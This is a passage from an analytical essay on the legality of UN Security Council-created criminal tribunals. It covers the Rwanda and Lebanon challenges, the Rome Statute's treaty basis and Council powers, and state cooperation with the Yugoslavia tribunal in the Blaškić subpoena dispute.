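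This shows that the judges were right to answer the question, but not that their answer was correct. Stronger support comes from outside the tribunal, from the General Assembly. In paragraph 44 the judges noted that the Assembly had elected the tribunal's judges, approved its budget and encouraged its work in several resolutions, and they cited four dated from December 1993 to December 1994. This partly answers the complaint that the wider membership had no say. It does not settle the legal question, because the Assembly cannot give the Council a power it lacks under the Charter, and a government might vote to fund an existing tribunal without endorsing the way the Council created it.

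Still, the later conduct of a treaty's members is evidence of what the treaty means. The judges relied on such conduct in paragraph 30 to show that a civil war can be a threat to the peace, and they could have relied on it here too. As Sidhwa observed, no substantial number of states had challenged the tribunal's creation, when the Council decided on it or afterwards. However, when Brazil voted in 1993, it expressly reserved its position on the Council's general powers.

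## Rwanda and Lebanon: how later judges treated challenges to Council-created courts

### The court Rwanda asked for and voted against

The Security Council created its second tribunal, for Rwanda, eleven months before the Tadić appeals judges ruled on the first. New Zealand's representative said in the UN Security Council's *3453rd Meeting* (1994) that between 500,000 and a million people may have died in Rwanda in little more than three months that year. A UN commission of experts had found that the organisers planned the genocide months ahead.

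Rwanda's new government had asked for an international court. Its representative, Mr Bakuramutsa, said such a court would be free of any suspicion of vengeance and could more easily reach suspects who had fled abroad. Yet Rwanda, which held an elected seat on the Council that year, voted against *Security Council resolution 955 (1994)* on 8 November 1994. Its seat gave it no veto, and the resolution passed with thirteen votes in favour and China abstaining.

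Bakuramutsa gave seven reasons. The tribunal could try only crimes committed in 1994, but Rwanda wanted it to cover massacres from October 1990 onward, which he called pilot projects for the genocide. It would have only six trial judges, and would share its prosecutor and appeals judges with the Yugoslavia tribunal. The statute did not give genocide priority over lesser crimes. Countries that had taken part in Rwanda's civil war could propose judges and help elect them. Convicts might serve their sentences abroad, under the control of foreign governments. The tribunal could not impose the death penalty, so the planners might live while people who had merely followed them faced execution under Rwandan law. Finally, the Council had not agreed to put the court in Rwanda.

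The sponsors had already made concessions, moving the starting date back from April to January 1994 and mentioning the possibility of imprisonment in Rwanda. New Zealand thought the death penalty was Rwanda's main concern and said it could never support a court that imposed it. Madeleine Albright, for the United States, said the Council could not meet all of Rwanda's concerns and keep broad support. She preferred creating the tribunal to waiting for "an agreement that would never come".

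Rwanda could have declined to join a treaty-based court, but the Council used Chapter VII to bind it to a tribunal whose terms it had just rejected. This damaged Rwanda's goodwill, which mattered because most of the witnesses and crime scenes were in Rwanda. China's representative, Li Zhaoxing, said China abstained partly because the tribunal would find it difficult to do its work without Rwanda's full cooperation. He added that China still did not favour invoking Chapter VII "at will" to create tribunals. Brazil again voted in favour with serious reservations.

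### Kanyabashi and a threat to the peace inside one country

Joseph Kanyabashi, a former mayor of Ngoma in Rwanda, was arrested in Belgium, an example of the third-country problem Bakuramutsa had described. He challenged the tribunal's legality, and on 18 June 1997 a trial chamber upheld its creation.

The chamber treated the challenge as an objection to jurisdiction, as the appeals judges in Tadić had done. On whether there was a threat to the peace, its position was closer to that of the Tadić trial judges. According to the passages quoted in the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Defence Appeals Against the Trial Chamber's Decision* (2012), the chamber held that the Council has a wide margin of discretion, and that whether a threat existed was "a matter to be decided exclusively by the Security Council". It said that such decisions depend on social and political factors that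 judges cannot weigh objectively. Yet although it had left this question to the Council, the chamber also took judicial notice of the events surrounding the genocide (that is, accepted them without requiring proof) as justification for creating the tribunal.

The question was harder than in Tadić, because the civil war in Rwanda had ended in July 1994, before the UN Security Council acted, and most of the killing had taken place inside one country. There were still effects across borders. New Zealand told the Council that people responsible for the genocide now controlled the refugee camps in neighbouring states, and the tribunal could also try crimes that Rwandans had committed there. France and Pakistan relied on a broader theory that the gravity of the crimes was itself a threat to international peace. Under that theory, the Council could create a court for atrocities that never affected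 another state.

An argument from Rwanda's sovereignty was also weak, because Rwanda had requested a tribunal and its objections on 8 November concerned the statute, not the Council's power to adopt one. Bakuramutsa said his government still wanted an international court. In any case, Article 25 of the Charter makes no exception for a member that votes against a binding decision.

Later judges at the Rwanda tribunal were less willing to discuss the matter. In the Karemera case of 2001, another trial chamber held that it had no authority to assess the legality of Council decisions, including Resolution 955. The Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals also amended their procedural rules to define a challenge to jurisdiction narrowly, as the Special Tribunal for Lebanon recounted. In 2004, a panel of appeals judges used the new definition to reject a challenge by Joseph Nzirorera, another defendant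 before the Rwanda tribunal. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges did the same in their own cases. The Tadić judges had said that only an express provision could take away a court's power to examine its founding, and the tribunals placed this restriction in their own rules; the Council had not adopted one.

### Lebanon: an agreement or a resolution?

On 14 February 2005, a bombing killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and others. The Lebanese government asked for an international tribunal, then negotiated and signed an agreement with the UN to create one. The agreement could not take effect until Lebanon ratified it, which never happened. Security Council Report's *The Rule of Law* (2015) attributes the failure to ratify to internal politics. The prime minister, backed by most of parliament, asked the Council to step in, but the president opposed it.

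On 30 May 2007, the Council decided in Resolution 1757, under Chapter VII, that the provisions of the annexed text would enter into force on 10 June unless Lebanon ratified the agreement first. Ten members voted in favour, one more than the minimum. China, Russia, Indonesia, Qatar and South Africa abstained.

Unlike the two earlier courts, the new one dealt with a single assassination and any connected attacks, applied Lebanese criminal law, and was not a UN organ. It had no share of the UN budget, and GlobaLex's *Researching the Special Tribunal for Lebanon (STL)* (2022) reported that it would soon close for lack of money.

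The Lebanon tribunal's first defendants, Salim Ayyash, Mustafa Badreddine, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra, all challenged its legality. Whether it was lawful depended partly on whether the agreement or the Council's resolution had created it. If the agreement had, Lebanon's failure to ratify it probably made the tribunal unlawful. If the resolution had, the Lebanese constitution did not matter, and the defence would have to show that the Council had exceeded its Charter powers.

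The defence teams disagreed about the tribunal's legal basis. Ayyash's team disputed that the resolution was the sole basis and wanted the judges to consider violations of the constitution. Oneissi's team argued that the Council cannot bring a treaty into force for a state that has not ratified it. Badreddine's team accepted that the tribunal rested on the resolution but challenged the resolution itself.

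All five appeals judges of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon held that the Council's resolution was the tribunal's legal basis. They relied on its wording, which put into force the "provisions" of an annexed document, not the agreement. They also pointed to Resolution 687 of 1991. Iraq and Kuwait had signed minutes on their border in 1963. Iraq never ratified them, but the Council imposed the border without turning the minutes into a treaty. Likewise, the Council had imposed duties from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on North Korea after it withdrew from the treaty. The judges left open whether the Council could ever force a state into an agreement as such.

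This is legally convincing, but a Lebanese critic might see it as a drafting trick, since the Council imposed the same terms that Lebanon's constitutional process had failed to approve. Even Security Council Report wrote that the Council "brought the agreement into force", the reading the judges rejected. The judges also noted that Lebanon's government had requested the tribunal and was cooperating with it. Those facts made the result easier to defend politically, but on the judges' reasoning the tribunal would have been just as lawful if the government had opposed it.

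### Why the Ayyash judges declined to review the resolution

The tribunal's trial judges ruled first, on 27 July 2012. Naharnet, a Lebanese news site, reported that they considered the defence motions challenges to the tribunal's legality, not its jurisdiction, so the judges did not have to settle them before trial. They also saw no need to review the claim that the Council had infringed Lebanon's sovereignty. JURIST's *Lebanon tribunal confirms jurisdiction over accused Hariri assassins* (2012) reported that Lebanon had never made that complaint and had complied with the resolution. In Tadić, by contrast, the appeals judges had let the defendant raise a sovereignty objection himself.

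The tribunal's Rule 90 defined a challenge to jurisdiction "exclusively" as a claim that the charges fell outside the tribunal's subject matter, period or territory. The appeals judges held that this gave the defendants no automatic right to appeal on legality. They heard Badreddine and Oneissi only because the trial judges had given the two men permission to appeal, and by a majority they turned away Ayyash, who had not asked for permission. On 24 October 2012 they unanimously dismissed the appeals. Four of the five judges held that the tribunal had no authority to review Resolution 1757.

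The majority of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon began by noting that neither the tribunal's statute nor the UN Charter gives anyone the power to review the Council. They reasoned that if the ICJ has at most a limited and unclear power to consider such questions incidentally, a temporary tribunal outside the UN system must have less. They also thought the Council's voting rules provided an internal check.

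The majority then explained why it would not follow Tadić. The Tadić judges had called their review of the resolution incidental. The majority thought this absurd, because a finding that the resolution was invalid would have ended every case before the tribunal and defeated the Council's decision. It also objected to the Tadić judges relying on the two ICJ opinions. The Council and the General Assembly had asked for those opinions, which were not binding, whereas nobody had asked the Yugoslavia tribunal for advice about its founding.

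The distinction between advice and a binding ruling is fair. The argument about consequences is weaker, because "incidental" describes why a court takes up a question, not how much depends on the answer. A court must still decide whether it may try someone, even if a negative answer would be inconvenient.

The majority's best argument was that it had no standard to apply. The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council need not give reasons for finding one, so judges would have to guess which facts the Council had considered and how it had weighed them. The majority said much the same about the choice of measures, and noted that the Council had already created criminal courts in 1993 and 1994. It cited the 1993 tribunal as a precedent even though China had insisted that year that it must not become one.

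The majority affirmed that the Council had "legally established" the tribunal, which is in some tension with its holding that it could not examine whether the Council had acted lawfully. Wählisch (2017), in *The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, Appeals Chamber*, describes the decision as affirming the court's legality, but the majority did so only by assuming that the resolution was valid. The trial judges had answered some of the defence's arguments anyway, as the Tadić trial judges had done, and the majority called this an error.

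### Baragwanath's dissent

Judge David Baragwanath, who presided, agreed that the appeals must fail but thought the judges had to explain why the resolution was lawful. His separate opinion in the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's decision started from a criminal court's ordinary duty to consider every arguable defence. His example was *Boddington*, an English case in which a man who had smoked in a railway carriage argued that the no-smoking sign was unlawful. The lower court said this was a question for an administrative court, but the House of Lords held that the criminal court had to decide it because he had raised it as a defence.

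Baragwanath therefore gave little weight to Rule 90. If the resolution was invalid, so were the statute and the rules made under it, and an invalid rule could not stop a defendant from challenging the resolution. He accepted that the judges had an interest in the outcome but, like the Tadić judges, saw no other court that could decide the question.

On the problem of standards, he argued that judges are used to reviewing decisions that the law leaves largely to someone else's judgment, and that they adjust how closely they look. They can ask whether the necessary facts existed and whether the decision-maker considered them, without deciding whether they would have reached the same conclusion. In the Council's case, he would have intervened only if it had clearly exceeded its authority.

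Baragwanath then applied this test. The defence argued that by May 2007 Lebanon faced only serious political trouble, involving crimes under Lebanese law. It also pointed out that the Council merely issued a statement after Benazir Bhutto was assassinated in Pakistan later that year. Baragwanath replied that since 2003 the Council had repeatedly treated terrorist attacks inside one country as threats to international peace, including attacks in Colombia, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Bhutto statement used the same language, so in his view it supported the Council's finding on Lebanon, even though the Council had chosen a milder response. Attacks in Lebanon had continued until December 2005 and UN investigators had remained involved, so he found that the Council could reasonably have concluded that the threat was "still smouldering". He considered a court an appropriate response where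 the practical alternative was impunity.

Baragwanath's opinion shows that review need not paralyse the Council, and it is more persuasive than the majority's refusal to review the resolution. Review was most useful in this case because a bombing more than two years earlier was a debatable basis for Chapter VII, which put the facts much closer to the limit of the Council's powers than those in Tadić. Still, Baragwanath's test is so lenient that it is hard to imagine many resolutions failing it.

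### What a defendant or a state can still do

When a Council-created court won't review its own founding, a defendant can sometimes challenge the steps a state took to carry out the Council's decision. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon discussed two European examples, both about Council sanctions. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice reviewed the European law that put a resolution into effect, but said it had no power to review the resolution itself. In *Nada* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland could have done more to reduce the harm to the applicant within the limits of the Council's decisions. By the same reasoning, a suspect might contest his arrest or surrender in a national court. That might delay his appearance before the tribunal, but it would not close the tribunal, and it was of little use to the accused in the Hariri case, whom the tribunal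 tried in their absence.

A state's better options mostly come before the vote, when it can try to deny the resolution the nine votes it needs or find a permanent member willing to veto it. Afterwards, it can challenge the resolution in a dispute with another state at the ICJ, as Libya did in its case against the United Kingdom over the Lockerbie bombing. This is unlikely to succeed, since even Judge Weeramantry, who dissented in 1992, wrote that finding a threat to the peace was entirely within the Council's discretion. A government can also refuse to cooperate, though this breaches its duties under the Charter. If it cooperates without protest, judges may later cite that cooperation to reject any complaint about sovereignty, as they did with Lebanon.

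### How much of Tadić became settled law

The appeals judges of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon said that other tribunals' decisions did not bind them, though they often found those decisions persuasive. They also suggested that the Yugoslavia tribunal had become more cautious. In the 2006 Krajišnik case, its appeals judges considered a resolution that extended one judge's term, but did so "without assuming competence to adjudicate" on the resolution's validity.

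Baragwanath could cite one court that had followed Tadić on the question of review, the Special Court for Sierra Leone in Kallon (2004). But Sierra Leone and the UN had founded that court by agreement, so its judges could examine its legal basis without testing a use of Chapter VII. Kallon is therefore weak support for reviewing the Council's decisions.

The judges did not split in this way over the Council's power to create a court. The Rwanda judges upheld their tribunal, and Baragwanath found Resolution 1757 lawful on the merits. Even the majority that rejected Tadić on the power to review Council resolutions agreed with it that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. A government planning a new body under Chapter VII could rely on that reading with some confidence. It could not predict whether the body's judges would be willing to defend its legality, because that has depended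 on the wording of their procedural rules and on who was sitting.

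## Why the International Criminal Court was founded by treaty

While the Security Council was creating tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, other parts of the UN were planning a permanent criminal court. UN bodies had considered the idea on and off for 50 years, according to the United Nations' *Historic Meeting Seeks To Create Global Jurisdiction To Try Individuals* (1998). Trinidad and Tobago revived it in 1989 in connection with drug trafficking. Drafting a statute was the job of the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts whom the General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law.

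In its *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court with commentaries* (1994), the International Law Commission advised the General Assembly to call a conference at which states would conclude a treaty. The Commission finished its work in July 1994, fourteen months after the Security Council had founded the Yugoslavia tribunal, and could have recommended that the Council create this court too, which was plainly faster.

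### Resolution, Charter amendment or treaty

Several of the Commission's members wanted the Council and the Assembly to create the court by resolution, as a subsidiary organ of the UN. They thought this would reflect the will of the whole international community. They argued against a treaty much as Boutros-Ghali had in 1993, saying that the states where terrible crimes occurred were sometimes the least likely to join, so a treaty might produce a circle of "virtuous" states that would never need the court.

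The International Law Commission gave three reasons for preferring a treaty:

- Assembly resolutions do not bind states in matters outside the UN's own functioning, so they could not oblige a state to hand over a suspect.
- A treaty that a state accepts under its own constitution normally has the force of law there, and a government may need this before it can act against individuals.
- A UN organ can readily amend or revoke a resolution, which hardly suits a permanent court.

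The first reason applies to the Assembly but not to the Council, which had already required states to hand over suspects in Resolution 827. The second is about convenience, since the Council told states in the same resolution to change their domestic law where necessary. Only the third applies fully to the Council, and it concerns durability rather than legality. The Commission expressly took no position on how far Chapter VII extends because its members disagreed.

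Governments spoke more openly. A committee open to all UN members reviewed the draft in 1995, and a second, the Preparatory Committee, took over in 1996. The United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee on the Establishment of an International Criminal Court* (1996) records some support for creating the court by Council resolution and some reservations. Critics distinguished between creating a tribunal for a particular situation that endangered peace, which the Council had the power to do, and creating a court with general powers. Judge Sidhwa had raised the same doubt in his *Tadić* opinion less than a year earlier.

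It was doubtful that the Security Council could create a permanent court, because Article 39 of the UN Charter requires it first to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. When the Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993, it could cite the conflict in Bosnia. A permanent court would try future crimes in countries that could not yet be identified. A supporter might have replied that impunity for atrocities is itself a standing threat to peace, which is close to what France and Pakistan had said about Rwanda. But that argument would allow the Council to create a criminal court for the whole world with no end date, a power few governments wanted to concede.

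Some delegations considered an amendment to the UN Charter the ideal solution. It would make the court a principal organ of the UN, like the ICJ, with a statute that bound every member and funding from the regular UN budget. However, the UN had never added a principal organ, and under Article 108 an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Supporters argued in 1995 that people should not exaggerate the difficulty, because governments were already discussing how to restructure the Council, but those discussions produced no amendment.

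Other delegates thought a resolution of the General Assembly or the Security Council would be quick and feasible, and cited the ICJ's 1954 opinion on the UN's staff tribunal. Opponents objected that a recommendation might not give a criminal court the legal force it needed. This objection seems right for the General Assembly, which can set up a court for UN employees but cannot order a government to arrest a suspect.

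The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1995) records that many delegations favoured a treaty because the express consent of states would respect their sovereignty and give the court legal authority. A treaty would also let states negotiate the criminal law that would apply to their own citizens. Japan, for example, wanted more specific definitions of the crimes to protect defendants, according to the United Nations' *Committee Is Told Proposed International Criminal Court Should Be Complementary to National Jurisdictions* (1995). Adriaan Bos of the Netherlands, who chaired the 1995 committee, said that the court could function properly only if a substantial majority of the international community accepted it.

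Another complaint, made by Tadić's lawyers, was that the Council applied justice selectively by choosing which wars would get a tribunal. The Council can create a tribunal only when no permanent member vetoes it, so it is very unlikely to create one for a permanent member's own conduct. In 1995, delegates made the point more diplomatically, saying that a single permanent court would make further ad hoc tribunals unnecessary and bring stability and consistency. A treaty only partly achieves this, because a state that expects its conduct to be investigated can decline to join.

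### Whose consent the court needs

The International Law Commission had proposed a cautious system in which a state that joined the court would automatically accept its jurisdiction only over genocide. For other crimes, the state would file a separate declaration, which it could limit to certain crimes, conduct or periods. The court would then need acceptance from both the state holding the suspect and the state where the crime took place. One member of the Commission thought this system left the statute without real content.

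In 1995 some governments wanted automatic jurisdiction over all the main crimes. Opponents doubted that national parliaments would ratify such a treaty, and pointed to states' record of accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Others wanted to require the consent of the accused's own state as well, since that state also had jurisdiction over him and its constitution might bar it from extraditing him.

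The supporters of automatic jurisdiction largely won. Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, a state accepts the court's jurisdiction over the crimes covered by the statute when it joins. The court may act if the crime took place on the territory of a state party or if the accused is a national of one. A non-party can also accept jurisdiction by declaration. The court therefore needs a link to only one consenting state, whereas the 1994 draft required two.

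The drafters dropped the state holding the suspect from the list, which Mexico's delegate called regrettable. This leaves a large gap, because the court cannot try a general who commits atrocities at home in a non-member state and later retires to a member state unless his own state accepts the court's jurisdiction or the Council refers the situation.

### National courts come first

The Yugoslavia tribunal could take a case from a national court at any stage. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group* (1994) contrasted that "primacy" with its own plan, under which national courts and the new court would have concurrent jurisdiction. The new court would be "complementary", acting only where national trials were unavailable or ineffective.

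Governments disagreed about how strongly to favour national courts. Some delegations in 1995 wanted a strong presumption for them because evidence and witnesses are usually closer, language problems are fewer and trials are likely to be cheaper. Others thought the international court should always have primacy.

The final rule, in Article 17, requires the court to leave a case alone if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless that state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. A trial designed to shield the accused is a sign of unwillingness, and a state may be unable to act because its courts have collapsed. The ICC's own judges decide whether the test is met, so a government cannot block a case just by announcing an inquiry. Under Article 17, the ICC would have had to leave Tadić to the German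 authorities unless it found that their investigation was not genuine.

### What the Security Council can start and stop

The International Law Commission wanted to keep a role for the Council, so its draft let the Council refer a "matter" to the court under Chapter VII without the consent of any particular state. The Commission aimed to give the Council an alternative to creating new tribunals, without adding to its powers under the Charter. The Council would refer a whole situation, and the prosecutor would decide whom to charge.

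Although the court was founded by treaty, Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute lets the Security Council refer situations to it. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the Council can use a referral to impose the court's jurisdiction on a state that never joined. The Council has done so twice, for Darfur in Sudan and for Libya.

India objected in Rome that the Charter gave the Council no power to set up criminal courts, and that the statute would let the Council bind non-parties. Its delegate said the court's "first victim" would be the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The best reply is that when the Council refers a non-party to the court, that state's obligations come from the UN Charter, which it has joined, not the Rome Statute. If the *Tadić* judges were right that the Council can create a court under Article 41, it can presumably use one that already exists. India's objection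 was stronger if it was about fairness, because a permanent member outside the court can vote to refer another non-party and veto any referral of its own conduct.

The Council's power to stop cases changed more between the draft and the treaty. The Commission's draft barred any prosecution arising from a situation that the Council was dealing with under Chapter VII, unless the Council decided otherwise. The Commission denied that this was a mere veto, because the bar applied only when the Council was taking action to maintain or restore peace. But once the Council was acting, one permanent member could have blocked a prosecution by vetoing permission for it. In the 1995 committee, opponents of a role for the Council warned more generally that such a role would bring the veto into the court's work.

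Article 16 of the Rome Statute grew out of a 1997 proposal by Singapore. It lets the court proceed unless the Security Council adopts a Chapter VII resolution asking it to stop. Such a deferral lasts twelve months, and the Council can renew it. A permanent member can therefore keep a case going by vetoing a deferral, but it cannot use its veto to halt a case.

A deferral also needs nine votes, which can be hard to get. Kenya and the African Union repeatedly pressed the Council to defer the court's Kenyan cases. According to Security Council Report, a draft resolution to do so failed with seven votes in favor, none against and eight abstentions.

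### The vote in Rome

The conference met in Rome from 15 June to 17 July 1998. The United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998) counted delegations from 160 countries. Philippe Kirsch of Canada, who chaired the main committee, called the final text "a very delicate balance" and said delegates should consider it as a whole. Singapore's delegate complained that part of the text on jurisdiction had first appeared in the last minutes of the conference, and Uruguay's delegate said there had not been enough time to resolve many issues.

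On the last day, India and the United States tried to amend the package. India wanted to change the Council's role and add nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction to the list of banned weapons. The United States wanted the court to have jurisdiction over non-parties only if they had accepted its jurisdiction. Norway moved that the committee take no action on these proposals. Its motion on India's proposals passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions, and its motion on the United States' proposal passed by 113 to 17, with 25 abstentions.

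The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States had asked for an unrecorded vote, so there is no official list of how each state voted. The American, Chinese and Israeli delegates said publicly that they had voted against. Trinidad and Tobago, which had revived the idea of an international criminal court in 1989, abstained because the statute excluded the death penalty.

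In 1993 China insisted that states should found an international tribunal by treaty, but in 1998 it voted against the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Its delegate said that the court's jurisdiction should be based on the consent of states, and that China could not accept "universal jurisdiction" over the main crimes. That description was inaccurate, because Article 12 of the treaty requires a link to a consenting state's territory or nationals. On both occasions, however, China objected to a court that could act without the consent of every state concerned.

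France, the United Kingdom and Russia supported the statute, but the United States and China opposed it. Either could have vetoed it in the Security Council. At the treaty conference, they cast two of the seven votes against it, and the court went ahead without them. The Commission did not list this advantage of a treaty among its reasons, but by July 1998 it may have been the most important one. The disadvantage was that two of the world's most powerful states remained outside the court.

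### A non-party's soldier on a member's territory

Suppose Southland has joined the Rome Statute and Northland has not. A Northland soldier stationed in Southland is accused of murdering prisoners there as part of an armed conflict.

Southland can refer the situation to the court, or the prosecutor can ask the judges for permission to investigate. Northland's consent is unnecessary because the killings took place in Southland, which satisfies Article 12. Northland can still stop the case by genuinely investigating the soldier itself, since Article 17 protects any state with jurisdiction, including a non-party. The Security Council could also defer the case for a year.

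If the case goes ahead and the soldier is still in Southland, Southland must normally arrest and surrender him. Under Article 98 of the statute, however, the court may not ask Southland to break an agreement that requires Northland's consent to hand over its personnel. If he has already gone home, Northland has no duty under the treaty to send him back. If he had killed the prisoners in Northland, the court would have jurisdiction only if Northland accepted it or the Council referred the matter.

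The United States holds that this result binds states without their consent. In Rome, its delegate rejected the statute's "application over non-States parties". The objection is based on Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on third states. The United States still held this position in November 2026, when it was preparing new sanctions against the court.

Defenders of the court reply that Northland has no new obligations. It does not have to pay, cooperate or surrender anyone. Its soldier faces trial because he is accused of a crime in Southland, and every state may try foreigners for crimes on its own territory. Southland could prosecute him in its own courts without Northland's approval of its criminal code. By joining the Rome Statute, Southland has agreed that a court it shares with other states may exercise that power instead.

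This reply has several problems. A trial in The Hague may differ politically from one in Southland, because Northland can bargain with Southland's government but not with an independent prosecutor. If the soldier was carrying out official policy, the ICC's judges may also in effect have to judge a government that never accepted their authority. Delegation alone also cannot explain how the ICC could try Northland's serving president, because international law bars Southland's courts from doing so and Southland cannot delegate a power it lacks. The ICC's appeals judges held in 2019 that heads of state are not immune before an international court, but some governments reject that view.

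For an ordinary soldier or official, though, the delegation argument is convincing. The idea that a court might try someone without his own state's consent also predated the Rome conference. The Commission's 1994 draft did not require the consent of the accused's state of nationality, although some members had wanted it to. The draft did protect visiting troops. If Northland's forces had detained their own soldier under military law, Northland would have counted as the state holding the suspect, and the court would have needed its acceptance. The United States lost that safeguard when the drafters removed the holding state from the list of states whose acceptance the court needed.

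The Americans had a fair grievance about Article 124 of the final text, which let a state that joined refuse for seven years the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. A non-party had no such option, so in this respect it could be worse off than a new member.

Still, the United States had voted for the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which also tried people without needing their governments' specific agreement. It could argue that those governments had consented through the UN Charter. But the ICC, unlike any tribunal the Council might create, was not subject to a US veto.

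### Sixty ratifications and an exemption for peacekeepers

Delegates had argued for years about how many states should ratify the treaty before it took effect. Suggestions in the Preparatory Committee ranged from 25 to 90. A higher number would make the court more representative but delay its start. One suggestion was to require ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of them could then have blocked the court, as it could have in the Council, and the court would not exist because China, Russia and the United States have never ratified.

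The conference settled on 60 ratifications for the statute to take effect. Diplomats had expected reaching that number to take eight to ten years, but it took less than four (Human Rights Watch, 2002). On 11 April 2002 ten states deposited their ratifications together, which brought the total to 66, according to UN News' *Ratification ceremony at UN paves way for International Criminal Court*. Kirsch attributed the speed partly to a better understanding of the statute, including the rule that the court would step in only if a national system was unwilling or unable to act. The doubts delegates expressed in 1995 about parliaments and automatic jurisdiction proved too pessimistic, at least for these states.

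The treaty entered into force on 1 July 2002, almost eight years after the Commission's draft. The United States had signed it at the end of 2000 but announced in May 2002 that it would not ratify. It had failed to change Article 12 in Rome and then tried to limit the article's effect through the Security Council, where it had a veto.

On 30 June 2002 the United States vetoed a resolution to extend the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted immunity from the ICC for its nationals in peacekeeping operations (Scoop, 2002). The Council extended the mission for short periods while its members negotiated. On 12 July it unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, invoking Article 16. It asked the court not to investigate or prosecute current or former officials and personnel from non-parties for twelve months over acts connected with operations that the UN had established or authorised. The Council also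 said it intended to renew the request every July for as long as necessary.

This stretched Article 16. The article does not expressly require a deferral to concern a particular case, but pausing a case that might disrupt peace talks is easier to justify than protecting a whole class of people in advance. The Council also did not identify a threat to the peace, saying only that helping states contribute to peacekeeping was in the interests of international peace and security. This was a weak basis for using Chapter VII by the standard of the 1993 resolution on Yugoslavia.

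The Council renewed the exemption for another year in Resolution 1487 of 12 June 2003, but this time France, Germany and Syria abstained. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, warned against letting renewal become an annual routine. In 2004 the United States sought a third year, shortly after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Annan publicly urged the Council to refuse. The United States could not count on the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft on 23 June, so the exemption expired at the end of the month.

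The American veto was useful in 2002 because the United States could hold up a resolution on Bosnia that other governments needed. It did not help in the same way in 2004, when the United States needed votes to pass a resolution. The United States continued to rely on bilateral agreements in which other states promised not to surrender Americans to the court. Security Council Report noted that the Council's referrals of Darfur and Libya also kept a narrower exemption for peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court.

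## Arrests and evidence: the Yugoslavia tribunal compared with the Darfur and Libya referrals

Neither the Yugoslavia tribunal nor the ICC has had its own police, so both have depended on governments to arrest suspects, hand over documents and let investigators in. The Security Council used Chapter VII to create the tribunal in 1993, and again to refer Darfur to the ICC in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The tribunal eventually accounted for everyone it had indicted. By November 2026, the ICC had convicted one person over Darfur and had not opened a trial over Libya. This difference suggests that Chapter VII alone does not ensure that a court gets the arrests and evidence it needs.

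### Binding orders with no penalty attached

Article 29 of the tribunal's statute required states to help it investigate and prosecute, and to comply without undue delay with its orders, including orders to arrest someone or produce evidence. An early dispute about this duty concerned documents in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. On 15 January 1997 Judge McDonald, one of the trial judges in *Tadić*, issued subpoenas for documents to Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. She sent others to Bosnia and to the custodian of a Bosnian Croat military archive. Croatia said it was ready to cooperate but denied that the tribunal could subpoena a sovereign state. The trial chamber upheld the subpoenas in July, and Croatia appealed.

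In the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (29 October 1997), the appeals judges agreed with Croatia about the subpoenas. They defined a subpoena as an order backed by the threat of a penalty, and held that the tribunal could send one only to a private individual. The statute gave the tribunal no power to take enforcement measures against states, and the judges did not think an international court had such a power inherently. They also held that the tribunal could not subpoena Šušak in his role as minister, reasoning that an official acting for the state is its instrument, so the state alone is responsible for what he does. According to an ICTY press release, the prosecutor could still request a binding order addressed to Croatia alone.

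Croatia had also argued more broadly that the tribunal had jurisdiction only over individuals and so could not give orders to states. The judges called this "a manifest misconception". They accepted that under customary international law nobody can normally order a state to do anything, but described the tribunal's power to do so as unique. The power came from Resolution 827. The duty to obey applied to every UN member, not only the states that had fought, because suspects, witnesses and documents might be anywhere. A state outside the UN could accept the duty in writing, as Switzerland had in effect done by passing a law in 1995.

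The judges limited what the tribunal could demand. An order had to identify specific documents, explain their relevance, avoid putting an excessive burden on the state and allow enough time to comply. Prosecutors should ask for help first and seek an order only if a government refused.

If a state disobeyed an order, the tribunal could make a formal finding and report it to the Security Council, but could not recommend a response. The Council would decide on any sanctions under Chapter VII. The judges added that, after such a finding, any UN member could demand compliance, and other intergovernmental organisations could respond collectively, even with economic sanctions.

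By then the tribunal's president had reported failures to cooperate five times, and the Council had normally replied with a statement addressed to the offender. Security Council Report wrote that the Council had several times answered the tribunals with "vague and meaningless rhetoric". IWPR's *The Appeals Chamber 'Subpoena Decision'* (1997), a report by an organisation that followed the trials, pointed out that a binding order implies some penalty for disobedience, and that others, not the tribunal, had the power to impose one.

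The delay in obtaining evidence affected Blaškić's sentence. The trial judges gave him 45 years in prison in 2000. In 2004 the appeals judges cut this to nine years, relying partly on new evidence that included documents from Croatian archives. Croatia had been under the same legal duty throughout, but its government had changed after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999.

### How the tribunal accounted for all 161 people

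Arrests for the Yugoslavia tribunal were very slow at first. According to an encyclopedia article, *International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia*, the first eight indictments named 46 people. Between June 1995 and June 1996, the judges confirmed indictments against another 33 people, but only six of those reached the tribunal's detention unit in that time.

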